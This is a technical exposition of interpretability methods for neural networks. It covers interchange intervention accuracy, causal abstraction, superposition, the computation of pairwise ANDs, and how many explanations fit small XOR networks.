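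The Alpaca study showed in 2023 that the test could distinguish between algorithms in a general-purpose language model. Later work has mostly reduced the computation the search needs and automated more of it. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) record how swaps at many places in a network change its outputs, then match these patterns to the changes that each high-level variable should cause. Running DAS only at the best-matched places gave about the same accuracy as a full search, in roughly a quarter of the time on binary addition and a twentieth of the time on multiple-choice questions.

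### When the fit is only partial

Networks rarely reach an IIA of 1 on realistic tasks, so researchers have to decide what an intermediate score means. IIA averages over tests, but researchers could also use the worst disagreement over all interventions, as Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2019.

The choice of how to measure error matters, as an example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows. A high-level model rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten and adds them, and its answer should equal the true sum rounded down. For 23 + 14, both are 30. For 27 + 14, the model gives 30, but the true sum of 41 rounds down to 40. If all last digits are equally likely, the model is exactly right 55% of the time and off by 10 otherwise. The average error is 4.5, although no single error has that size.

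An IIA of 0.8 is ambiguous in the same way. The high-level model may be slightly wrong on all kinds of input, or right on some and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to tell which. They discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, then swap the aligned activations between pairs of the remaining inputs, in both directions. They link two inputs if every swap between them gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. They then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. To check that the division is not an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

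One test of this method used GPT-2, a small language model, trained to compute "(O1 and O2) or O3", where O1, O2 and O3 are simple facts about the input, each true half the time. The high-level model deliberately had only one variable, the final answer. At one place in the middle of the network, DAS found an alignment for this variable with an IIA of about 0.78. The method divided the inputs into two buckets, one where "O1 and O2" was false and one where it was true. Swaps within a bucket usually succeeded, while swaps between buckets often failed.

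One would expect this if the activations store only O3. When "O1 and O2" is false in both inputs, the answer equals O3, so swapping O3 has the same effect as swapping the answer. When it is true in both, the answer is always yes and no swap can change it. The swap fails only if O3 is false in the source and "O1 and O2" differs between the two inputs, which happens in 3 out of 16 cases. The expected IIA is therefore 13/16, or 0.81, which is close to the measured value, so the score came from a good representation of O3 rather than a noisy representation of the answer.

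Li and colleagues then added "O1 and O2" to the high-level model as a separate variable, and DAS located it almost perfectly elsewhere in the network. They repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker match, which split this variable into O1 and O2. They conclude that the network computes the formula as written and not the logically equivalent "(O1 or O3) and (O2 or O3)", although both versions fit its training data equally well.

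The method also works on networks that the researchers did not train. In one task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements (for example, that John fills a cup with beer) and answered a question about one of them. In the high-level model, the network finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs were linked. The position model held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between. A classifier that used the network's internal features selected a set of inputs on which IIA was 98%.

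High scores within a bucket also need to be compared with chance. One experiment with Llama-3.1-8B used the language spoken in a city as the variable. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but the method found buckets of English-speaking and of Spanish-speaking cities with scores around 98%. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The method also depends on the researcher to propose the task and a first high-level model, and its experiments mostly involve one variable at a time.

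### How precise is a score?

Since IIA usually comes from a sample, it has a margin of error, which papers often leave out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over two things that the researcher must state: how often each input occurs and how often each intervention occurs. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard bound due to Hoeffding says that with 95% confidence the true IIA lies within

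√(log(40) / 2n)

of the measured one. With 1,000 tests, a measured IIA of 0.80 could mean anything from about 0.76 to 0.84. Getting within 0.01 would take more than 18,000 tests.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the score seems good enough. This invalidates the bound, because a fluctuating score has many chances to look good. Asiaee uses intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so researchers can stop at any time. In the simplest version, these intervals are wider, with a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 tests, compared with 0.019 for a sample size fixed in advance.

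A second version of the interval is often much narrower. It is built by imagining, for each possible value of the true average, a gambler who bets against that value at fair odds after every test. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the interval excludes every value against which the gambler has done so. When nearly all tests give the same result, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values and the interval shrinks fast.

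Asiaee tried both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller networks that kept only some of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test took two images and had a set probability of swapping each retained neuron. One model, which kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most, had an estimated IIA of 0.99 when this probability was 10%. The betting method needed 64 samples to establish that the true value was at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

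When the probability rose to 50%, the same model's score fell to 0.69, and none of the 12 models tested came near 0.90. IIA measures fit only under a particular way of choosing interventions, so neither of the model's two scores is the single correct one, and an IIA reported without that choice is incomplete.

If a researcher tests 100 places in a network and reports the highest score, that score will be partly luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of places tested, which widens each confidence interval. The Alpaca scores are maxima over many layers and tokens, without this correction. The gap between 0.86 and 0.72 is probably too large to be due to luck, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.86 deserves less weight.

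### Sampled pairs and final answers

A perfect score on a sample does not rule out rare failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The failures could all involve one kind of input, such as the large numbers on which the hand-built network fails.

IIA also compares only final answers, whereas a constructive abstraction requires every variable to have the right value after an intervention. In the three-gate model, the answer is yes when B1 and B2 are both 1 or both 0. If a swap should leave both at 1 but sets both to 0, the answer is still yes and the swap counts as a success. Also setting B2 to 0 in both the model and the network would expose the error, because the model would then predict no while the network still answered yes. Tests that combine interventions are therefore more demanding, but Wu and colleagues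 took all the replaced values in each test from a single source.

The comparison also ignores the inside of the high-level model. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the answer this model gives after a swap, not its variables or how they are connected. Two algorithms that predict the same answers after every tested swap must therefore receive the same IIA, even if they work differently. Muratore and Mathis built a method on this observation that doesn't require an algorithm for finding the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher lists the four answer labels and specifies that, after a swap, the network should choose the label in the position that was correct for the source. On a standard benchmark, this method located variables about as well as an alignment trained on answers from a full algorithm, given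 the same amount of data and training.

A low score is also inconclusive. The search may have stopped at a poor rotation, the network may store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

Chang and colleagues conclude that a high IIA supports a correspondence on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of exactly 1 would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one.

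## What happens to the criterion when features outnumber neurons?

When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the exact form of the criterion cannot treat every feature as a separate variable. Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and the layer has too few neurons to form a separate group for every feature. Researchers can relax this requirement in several ways, but their choice affects how many mechanisms they find.

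### A limit on separate variables

If a layer of d neurons represents more than d features, an alignment cannot give every feature its own group of coordinates. A rotation re-describes the layer's d activations as d new coordinates, and an alignment sorts these into groups. Geiger and colleagues require each group to contain at least one coordinate and share none with other groups, so there can be at most d groups. With 50 neurons and 100 features, at least half of the features have no group of their own in that layer. This is an inference from the definitions, and it holds however the network learned its weights and however good the search for a rotation is.

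The definition of a translation allows any invertible map, which leaves a loophole in the limit. By a classical theorem of topology, a continuous invertible map always turns d real-valued coordinates into exactly d coordinates, so the limit applies to rotations and to smooth non-linear maps. A discontinuous map, however, can split one number into several. If a neuron stores three yes-or-no features as f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃, its eight possible values determine all three features, and one can set each binary digit without affecting the others. But a later layer could not read f₂ by measuring how far the activations extend along a direction, since f₂ switches on, off and on again as the number rises from 0 to 7, whereas features in superposition normally have directions. Allowing discontinuous maps would also make it much easier for an arbitrary model to pass.

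### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, with directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. Each feature has strength 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A feature's readout is the dot product of the activations with its direction, so a feature that is active by itself lowers the other two readouts by 0.5. Suppose the next layer treats a feature as present if its readout exceeds 0.4.

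| Active features | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other combinations follow by symmetry. The next layer is correct on all seven inputs with at most two active features. When all three features are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

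If the high-level model has one variable for the presence of each feature, we can test the variable for feature 1 with an interchange. The base input has only feature 2 and the source input has only feature 1, so the model predicts that both features will be present afterward. In the network, the component along w₁ is −0.5 in the base and 1 in the source, so replacing the first with the second adds 1.5w₁ to the activations. The readout of feature 1 correctly becomes 1, but the readout of feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.25. The test fails because feature 2 is no longer read as present.

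If we instead add w₁ itself to the base, both readouts are 0.5 and the test passes. Feature 1 is absent from the base, but interference from feature 2 makes its readout there −0.5. The swap removes this interference along with the old value, so it moves the activations too far.

Of the 49 ways to pair the seven inputs as base and source, three would require all three features to be active together. On the remaining 46, the swap gives the right result for all three features 37 times, an IIA of 0.80. Making no change would score 0.54. Adding w₁ when only the source has feature 1, and subtracting it when only the base does, gives the right result every time. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix the failed test but break others. For example, if the base is empty and the source has only feature 2, the swap raises the readouts of features 2 and 3 to 0.25, so both would wrongly count as active.

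Neither swapping nor adding behaves like setting a variable. With swaps, a later intervention on the same variable replaces the earlier one, as it should, but the order of interventions on different variables matters. If we start from an empty layer and set the component along w₁ to 1, then do the same for w₂, the readout of feature 1 ends at 0.25. If we reverse the order, the readout of feature 2 ends at 0.25 instead. The order of additions doesn't matter, but repeated additions accumulate, so adding w₁ twice to a layer that contains feature 2 reduces the readout of feature 2 to 0.

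We could refine the rule to add w₁ only when feature 1 is absent, which works until an intervention activates all three features. Suppose features 2 and 3 are active, and we switch feature 1 on and then feature 2 off. The first step sets the layer to zero, so feature 2 already looks absent and the second step does nothing. If we switch feature 2 off first, we end with features 1 and 3 active. The three features therefore behave like separate variables only if they are never all active at once.

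### Ways around the limit

One solution is to merge features into joint variables. In the example, a single variable with seven values could describe every sparse input exactly. But merging loses the distinctions the researcher wanted to make, since intervening on the joint variable doesn't show whether features 1 and 2 have separate roles. Joint variables also become unwieldy, since a layer with 100 yes-or-no features, at most two of them active, has 5,051 possible states. Merging everything leaves only the claim that the layer causes the output, which is true of almost any network.

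Researchers can also test one feature at a time, using a separate high-level model for each. A model with one variable needs only one group, so all 100 features of a 50-neuron layer could pass, even though no exact model could contain all 100 variables. Such tests can also miss damage to other features. In the two-neuron example, every swap would succeed if a researcher checked only whether feature 1 had the right value.

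A third option is to accept an approximate fit on sparse inputs. Researchers choose the probability of each intervention, so they can exclude interventions that activate too many features. This is more reasonable in large layers than in the two-neuron example. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example, so swapping and adding give nearly the same result if few features are active. But the number of features then depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. For any fixed amount of overlap, the number of directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Geiger and colleagues think that the right standard depends on the purpose, and that safety work may require a perfect fit on some kinds of input.

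The most common approach in practice uses a dictionary, a list of more directions than the layer has neurons. It describes the activations as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m + e

where e is an error term for whatever the dictionary misses. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary and tries to use only a few features on each input. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that researchers at Anthropic found about twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought it likely that they were still short by orders of magnitude.

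A researcher can treat the strengths f₁ to f_m as causal variables and change one of them by adding a multiple of its direction. But different strengths can produce the same activations, as (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) do in the two-neuron example. After an edit, the autoencoder may therefore compute different strengths from the ones the researcher set. If the researcher leaves the error term unchanged, part of the mechanism may stay hidden in it, but deleting it may change the network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the feature. The exact criterion does not cover dictionary features when they outnumber the neurons, though they can satisfy the approximate one.

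### Computing every pairwise AND

The functions a network computes from its features outnumber its neurons by even more than the features do. In the pairwise-AND task of Hänni and colleagues, a layer receives m yes-or-no features, at most s of which are present on any input. It must make the AND of each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs available to later layers. An AND counts as available if some weighted sum of the neurons is less than ε away from the AND's true value (0 or 1) on every input.

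This is stricter than requiring a threshold to separate the inputs where a function is 1 from those where it is 0. Hänni and colleagues show that separation is not enough for further computation. If two features have values arbitrarily close to their thresholds, there may be no layer that makes their AND separable, because a layer cannot turn an arbitrarily small difference into a large one.

Each neuron in this construction reads a random subset of the features, and the readout for a pair of features averages the neurons that read both. A neuron reads any given feature with probability p = (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons. On average, dp² neurons read both members of a pair, and only a fraction p of these also read any given third feature, so averaging dilutes the third feature's effect.

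To take some illustrative numbers, suppose that there are 1,000 features, 40,000 neurons and p = 0.05. There are 499,500 pairs, about twelve for every neuron. About 100 neurons read both members of a given pair. With three active features, their average activation is as follows:

| Active features | Average activation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
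| One member and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.007 | 0 |

The readout is close to correct in all three cases, but it gets worse when more features are active. With one member of the pair and 20 other features active, the average is 1, the same as for a genuine pair with nothing else active. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active features, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many neurons. For a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, although the number of pairs grows as m².

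If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer needs about √m/ε² neurons, again ignoring logarithms. Deeper networks need more, because errors from one layer enter the next and could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. With this design, a network can use about m^(2/3)s² neurons per layer to imitate a deep logical circuit with m features per layer.

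In the illustrative network, the 100 or so neurons that read both feature 1 and feature 2 compute their AND. Each of these neurons also belongs to about 1,250 other pairs. If a researcher raises all 100 activations by 1 to make this AND look true, its readout rises by 1. The readout of any pair that shares one feature with it, such as features 1 and 3, rises by about 0.05, and the readout of a pair that shares none rises by about 0.0025. A test of one AND would therefore change any other readout only slightly, even though the ANDs share neurons.

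Intervening on several ANDs at once can also change the readout of another AND. If the researcher does the same for the 20 ANDs that pair feature 1 with features 2 to 21, the readout for the AND of features 1 and 22 also rises by about 1, making it appear true. No sparse input would make 20 ANDs true, so an approximate criterion restricted to sparse inputs would exclude this experiment. A criterion that let researchers set variables freely would count it as a failure.

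### Capacity limits and weights

Adler and Shavit ask how many functions a layer could compute in principle. In their version of the task, the network must compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs and pass the results on in superposition, and its weights determine which ANDs are on the list. They prove that this takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, and they construct a network that needs only about √m′ log m′. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, or about 100,000 for 1,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors. Storing m′ features takes only about log m′ neurons, so a layer can store far more features than it can compute.

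The lower bound comes from counting possible tasks. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible ANDs, so specifying an ordered list of 1,000 of them takes about 19,000 bits, or 19 per AND. A network that performs the right task must contain this information in its weights and biases, because nothing else distinguishes it from a network that performs a different task. If each weight and bias holds eight bits, a network with a single square weight matrix needs at least 49 neurons. The proof applies to any architecture. The bound keeps the same form if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is less than half. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

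This is consistent with the construction in which the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. Hänni and colleagues compute all pairs, so there is no list to choose, and they count only the neurons, not the readouts. Each pair has its own set of readout weights, and these hold the information about which AND is which. Making a function available to be read therefore takes far fewer neurons than delivering it to the next layer.

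The capacity limit leaves more room for locating mechanisms in weights than in neurons. A square layer has n² weights and computes fewer than n² ANDs, so counting alone does not rule out a separate group of weights for each AND. Adler and Shavit's network comes fairly close to having such groups. In the simplest case, each feature takes part in at most one AND, and each AND is assigned a small random set of neurons, called its code. The network sends both of the AND's input features to every neuron in the code. With a bias of −1, each of these neurons receives 1 if both features are present, 0 if one is and −1 if neither is, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. Different codes overlap slightly, so the next step averages over each code, and thresholds then remove the remaining noise.

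Since the inputs are in superposition, the layer must also decode them. If u_j is the list of weights that reads feature j from the incoming activations, the full weight matrix is

W = Σ sᵢ(u_j + u_k)ᵀ, summed over all ANDs i

where j and k are the two features of AND i, and sᵢ is 1 for neurons in its code and 0 for the rest. Each AND contributes one term. In a large network of this kind, a neuron belongs to the codes of roughly √m′ ANDs, while a typical weight receives contributions from only a few, however large the network becomes. Methods that decompose a network's weights look for terms like these.

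Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices together before using the network, so the separate terms are not visible in the finished network. When there are more terms than neurons, the same matrix can also be written as a sum of this kind in infinitely many ways. The weights alone therefore do not show which terms the designers used, even in a network built with one term per AND.

Features that take part in many ANDs need a different method because the codes of their ANDs would interfere too much. For these features, Adler and Shavit give each input feature a reusable code and compute an AND where two codes overlap, much as Hänni and colleagues do. They report that later work also found dedicated codes for ANDs in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

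### What training finds

Trained networks can also share neurons much more thoroughly than these designs do. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on all pairwise ANDs of 100 features, with exactly three active at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons to compute 4,950 ANDs, followed by a linear readout with separate weights for each AND. Its inputs and outputs were not in superposition, unlike those of Adler and Shavit's network, so only the neurons were scarce.

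Every neuron in the trained network read every feature, using one of two weights. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features, this divides the neurons into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both features, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other 98 features, their activations are:

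| Class of neuron | Neither feature | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + C − B1 − B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the last row by 4 gives the AND. Other active features add noise, but the readout averages over the many neurons in each class.

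Every neuron belongs to one of the four classes for every pair, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. Newgas found the same arrangement even with as many neurons as ANDs, where one neuron per AND would have solved the task perfectly. This is evidence that a shortage of neurons is not the only reason networks share them. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation out. Newgas also estimates that sharing is more accurate than the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues when few features are active, because the readout can average over more neurons. The estimate relies on approximations that he does not prove. With ten or more active features, training began to find worse solutions, such as outputs that simply rose with how many of the pair's two features were active.

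Each AND in this network involves every neuron in the layer, so looking for the right group of neurons is pointless. The ANDs differ only in their patterns of plus and minus signs across the layer. If half of the weights were positive and half negative, two such patterns would typically overlap by about 0.03 with 1,000 neurons. Swapping along one pattern would therefore barely disturb any one other AND, and an approximate test could still tell the ANDs apart.

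### Readable functions and used functions

Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout could still recover the ANDs, with a similar pattern of weights. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues prove a related result for a wide layer with random weights and no bias. Their readout for the AND of two features adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs, and scales the result. When both features are present, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite-sign weights partly cancel, so the difference is positive on average. When either feature is absent, the two sets of neurons behave alike and the difference is about zero.

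Nobody trained this layer to compute ANDs, so the fact that a function is readable cannot show that the network has a mechanism for it. Many other functions are readable too. The exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present, satisfies

XOR = f₁ + f₂ − 2 × AND

so anyone who can read the two features and their AND can also read their XOR. In Newgas's network, the four classes are enough to read every one of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two features, though some need larger readout weights and therefore pick up more noise. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that researchers could read the XOR of arbitrary concepts from the activations of language models. They also warn that some features found by sparse autoencoders may play no part in the model's computation, even if a feature's direction explains, say, 80%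 of the variance.

To have a causal role, a value must be readable and must also affect later computation. In the frozen network, the trained readout gives the ANDs this effect. If Newgas had attached a readout for XORs to the same random neurons, the XORs would have had it instead. What a layer computes, in the causal sense, therefore depends partly on the layers that follow. Checking downstream use rules out many functions that are readable from a layer but not used by later ones.

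When features interfere, whether a network uses a particular feature is a matter of degree. Suppose later layers of the illustrative 40,000-neuron network use the AND of features 1 and 3 but ignore the AND of features 1 and 2. Switching on the unused AND still raises the readout of the used one by 0.05. A researcher who measured precisely enough would find an effect and might conclude that the network uses both. Error correction can sharpen the distinction, because a layer that sets small values to zero removes the shift of 0.05 but responds to a change of 1. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations had little effect on its outputs, but they regard this as only weak evidence of error correction. Tests of use should therefore make changes as large as those that real inputs cause, and report the size of the effect.

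Newgas's network would be a good place to try this, since its task is known. A researcher could swap the pattern that represents one AND and check that this AND's output changes while the other 4,949 stay the same. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a similar experiment on their 50-neuron network, but they moved activation strengths from one set of neurons to another instead of giving a variable its value from a different input.

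Even a clean result would leave researchers free to choose between different sets of variables, as in hierarchical equality, where either B1 and B2 or D1 and D2 would do. Suppose a later layer reads only one function of features 1 and 2, their XOR. One researcher describes the earlier layer with the variables f₁, f₂ and AND, and another uses f₁, f₂ and XOR. If both features start absent and f₁ is changed to 1 while the other two variables are held fixed, the output in the first description changes from 0 to 1, since it equals f₁ + f₂ − 2 × AND. In the second description the output stays at 0, because it depends only on XOR. Both researchers are right about which activations the later layer uses, yet they disagree about whether feature 1 has a direct effect on the output and whether the network has a mechanism for AND.

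## How many different explanations pass the same tests?

Tens of thousands of explanations can pass the same tests, even in a network with fewer than ten neurons. Many of them are compatible with each other, so the number of competing explanations is smaller than the total.

### When do two explanations conflict?

Two correct models can describe the same computation at different levels of detail. In the petition example, one model counts the yes votes in each of three groups, and another could count only the total. Both correctly predict whether the petition passes, and neither contradicts the other. The same is true of the three-gate model of hierarchical equality and the version without B2.

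Researchers may also find one algorithm in several places. If a network carries the value of a variable B1 unchanged through three layers, swapping that value can work in any of them. The claims that B1 is in layer 1 and that it is in layer 2 are then both true, and either would be false only if it added that B1 is nowhere else.

Models conflict when they have different internal variables and predict different effects from the same intervention. If the three-gate model is right about a group of neurons, replacing their activations with those from another input changes the answer whenever the left pair matches in only one of the two inputs. If the neurons instead store the identity of the first item, the same swap should sometimes have a different effect, so an experiment can show which model is wrong.

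Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use a broader definition of incompatibility. They call two explanations of the same behaviour, reached by the same method, incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Under this definition, a value that passes through two layers would give two incompatible explanations, one for each layer. Their count, the most thorough so far, therefore includes some explanations that do not really conflict.

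### Two sets of variables for one circuit

Models can also look like competing explanations because they use different variables for the same information. For example, in the second circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe for hierarchical equality, D1 equals B1 and D2 equals the final answer. B2 can be computed from these two variables, since it is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

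| Left pair | Right pair | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of the facts "the left pair matches", "the right pair matches" and "the answer is yes" determine the other, so a third model could store B2 and the answer.

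Suppose we set B1 to 0 in the three-gate model. B2 still depends on the last two items, and the answer becomes XNOR(0, B2), which is the opposite of B2. To do the same thing in the second circuit, we set D1 to 0 and give D2 a new function:

D2 = XNOR(0, XNOR(A3, A4)) = 1 − XNOR(A3, A4)

D2 is now 1 exactly when the last two items differ. We cannot set D2 to a constant, because B2 would then stop depending on A3 and A4. (The paper's example sets D1 to 1 and D2 to XNOR(A3, A4), but this corresponds to setting B1 to 1.) If we also set B2 to 1, D2 becomes a constant 0, whichever intervention comes first.

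Translating in the other direction is just as awkward, because setting D1 to 0 and leaving D2 alone corresponds to changing both B1 and B2. For example, on the input A, A, B, C, B1 goes from 1 to 0 and B2 goes from 0 to 1, so the answer stays at no. An intervention on one variable in either model can be an intervention on two variables in the other. Once we translate the interventions, the two models always make the same predictions.

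Both models can even fit the same layer of one network exactly. In the hand-built network, B1 corresponds to neurons U1 and U2, and B2 to U3 and U4. Rotating each pair of neurons by 45 degrees gives new coordinates proportional to the pair's sum and difference. The difference U1 − U2 is 0 if the left pair matches and 1 or −1 otherwise, so it can stand for D1. The sums U1 + U2 and U3 + U4 are equal exactly when the answer is yes, so together they can stand for D2.

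The next layer of this network uses only the sums. Swapping the difference therefore never changes the answer, as the second circuit predicts for D1, and swapping both sums always produces the source's answer, as it predicts for D2. Both models would have an IIA of 1, although "the left pair matches" affects the answer in one and not in the other. The two models are compatible because the layer records this fact twice, in a sum that affects the answer and in a difference that doesn't. Researchers using the two models would no longer disagree once they specified which coordinates they meant.

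Geiger, Harding and Icard still hesitate to say that the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm, because nothing in that circuit has B2 as its value. The closest thing to B2 is a set of operations that each replace functions in the circuit, and these may be too unnatural to count as setting a variable.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues chose networks so small that they could search nearly all possible explanations. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of equal width, and one output for each logic gate it had to learn. The team followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

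One strategy starts with a circuit. The researchers listed the subnetworks, ran each one with every other neuron and connection removed, and called it a perfect circuit if it still gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for interpretations of each perfect circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, layer by layer, so that the gates' values were consistent with the activations.

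The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that could play the role of each internal variable. A mapping is perfect if every variable has an IIA of 1. To avoid counting nearly identical mappings separately, the researchers kept only those not contained in another perfect mapping, which they called minimal.

Each strategy can fail to give a unique result in two ways, because both the algorithm and its place in the network may vary. All four failures occurred in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR:

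| What might have been unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the two algorithms tested fit |
| The place of an algorithm | 159 perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms |

A network with six hidden neurons has 45,543 interpreted circuits and 159 mappings. The researchers conclude that most of these explanations are incompatible and that there is no agreed criterion for choosing between them.

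### How many of them are rivals?

The paper lists some results for another XOR network of the same size, so we can check how different the explanations are. This network had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 interpretations between them. One circuit had 24 interpretations, many of which differ only in what would happen in situations that no input causes.

For example, two neurons in the first hidden layer of that circuit stand for "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". According to one interpretation, a neuron in the next layer computes whether at least one of these statements is true. According to another, it copies the first statement. If neither input is 1, then not both are, so the interpretations agree on every input. They would disagree only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false. An interchange could create that state by setting the "not both" neuron to its value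 on 1, 1 while the network runs on 0, 0. The search for interpretations used only activations from ordinary inputs, so it could not distinguish them.

If we work out the value of every gate on all four inputs, only six of the 24 interpretations remain distinct. Even these six seem to be coarse descriptions of one computation. Each first-layer neuron in the circuit is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. To reduce these three levels to a yes-or-no variable, a researcher can put the cutoff in either of two places, so the variable means either "neither input is 1" or "not both inputs are 1". The neurons in the next layer also have three levels. A model with three-valued variables would therefore include all six interpretations, at least on ordinary inputs, but the search allowed only two values. We can't tell from one circuit how far the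 other counts would shrink, though the same sources of duplication were present throughout.

The search that started from algorithms was much more selective. Of the 56 logical formulas for XOR of the permitted depth, only four fit this network, with twelve mappings in total. These four amount to two algorithms. "A or B, and not both" becomes "not (both or neither)" if we swap 0 and 1 in each internal variable, and the other two formulas are related in nearly the same way. The second algorithm only adds a redundant step to the first, checking "A or B" again after computing XOR.

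Some of the mappings would also fail a stricter test. The formula "A or B, and not both" fits with "A or B" in either of two neurons, which we can call N0 and N2, and with "not both" in N1. Consider two experiments:

1. Run the network on 0, 0 and set N0 to its value on 0, 1. If N0 stands for "A or B", the answer should change to 1. Since this mapping has an IIA of 1, it does.
2. Run the network on 0, 1 and set both N2 and N1 to their values on 0, 0. If N2 stands for "A or B", the answer should be 0, because "A or B" is now false.

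N0, N1 and N2 have the same activations in both experiments, and the layer has no other neurons, so the answer must be 1 both times. The mapping that uses N2 therefore makes a false prediction. If we exchange N0 and N2 in this argument, the mapping that uses N0 fails too. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, so their tests did not include the second experiment. Constructive abstraction includes it, and so rules out both mappings. N0 and N2 may play the role of "A or B" only together, in which case the search reported two locations for one variable.

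None of this makes the explanation unique, but it does suggest that the algorithm-first counts, which are closest to the criterion of causal abstraction, better measure the remaining ambiguity. Networks with three neurons per hidden layer that learned a single gate had an average of 2.7 algorithms and about ten mappings, compared with 107,000 circuit interpretations.

### Wider networks and more tasks

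Networks with wider hidden layers had far more explanations. As the width increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

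Some growth was inevitable because wider networks have more connections. A network of width two has 10 connections, which one can keep or remove in about a thousand ways. A network of width five has 40, which gives about a trillion ways. The researchers also expected an opposite effect, since a wide network might leave most of its neurons unused, but the larger number of possibilities outweighed it.

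Multiple explanations still passed the tests after better training. When the researchers trained networks to a much lower error, the number of algorithms fell slightly and the number of mappings per algorithm stayed about the same. Noise in the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but increased the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Several explanations also fit untrained networks that computed a gate by chance.

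The counts did fall when one network had to learn several gates. The researchers kept the width at three and trained networks on between one and six gates at once, with the same two inputs and a separate output for each gate. Both kinds of count, averaged over the gates, fell significantly as the number of gates increased to four, with no clear change after that.

This suggests that a network that performs more tasks has fewer redundant neurons. In a network that computes only XOR, a neuron can often be left out, or take one of several roles, without affecting the answer. If other outputs also depend on that neuron, fewer of its possible roles are consistent with its activations. Large networks use the same neurons for many tasks, so fewer explanations of them might pass the same tests than the single-gate results imply.

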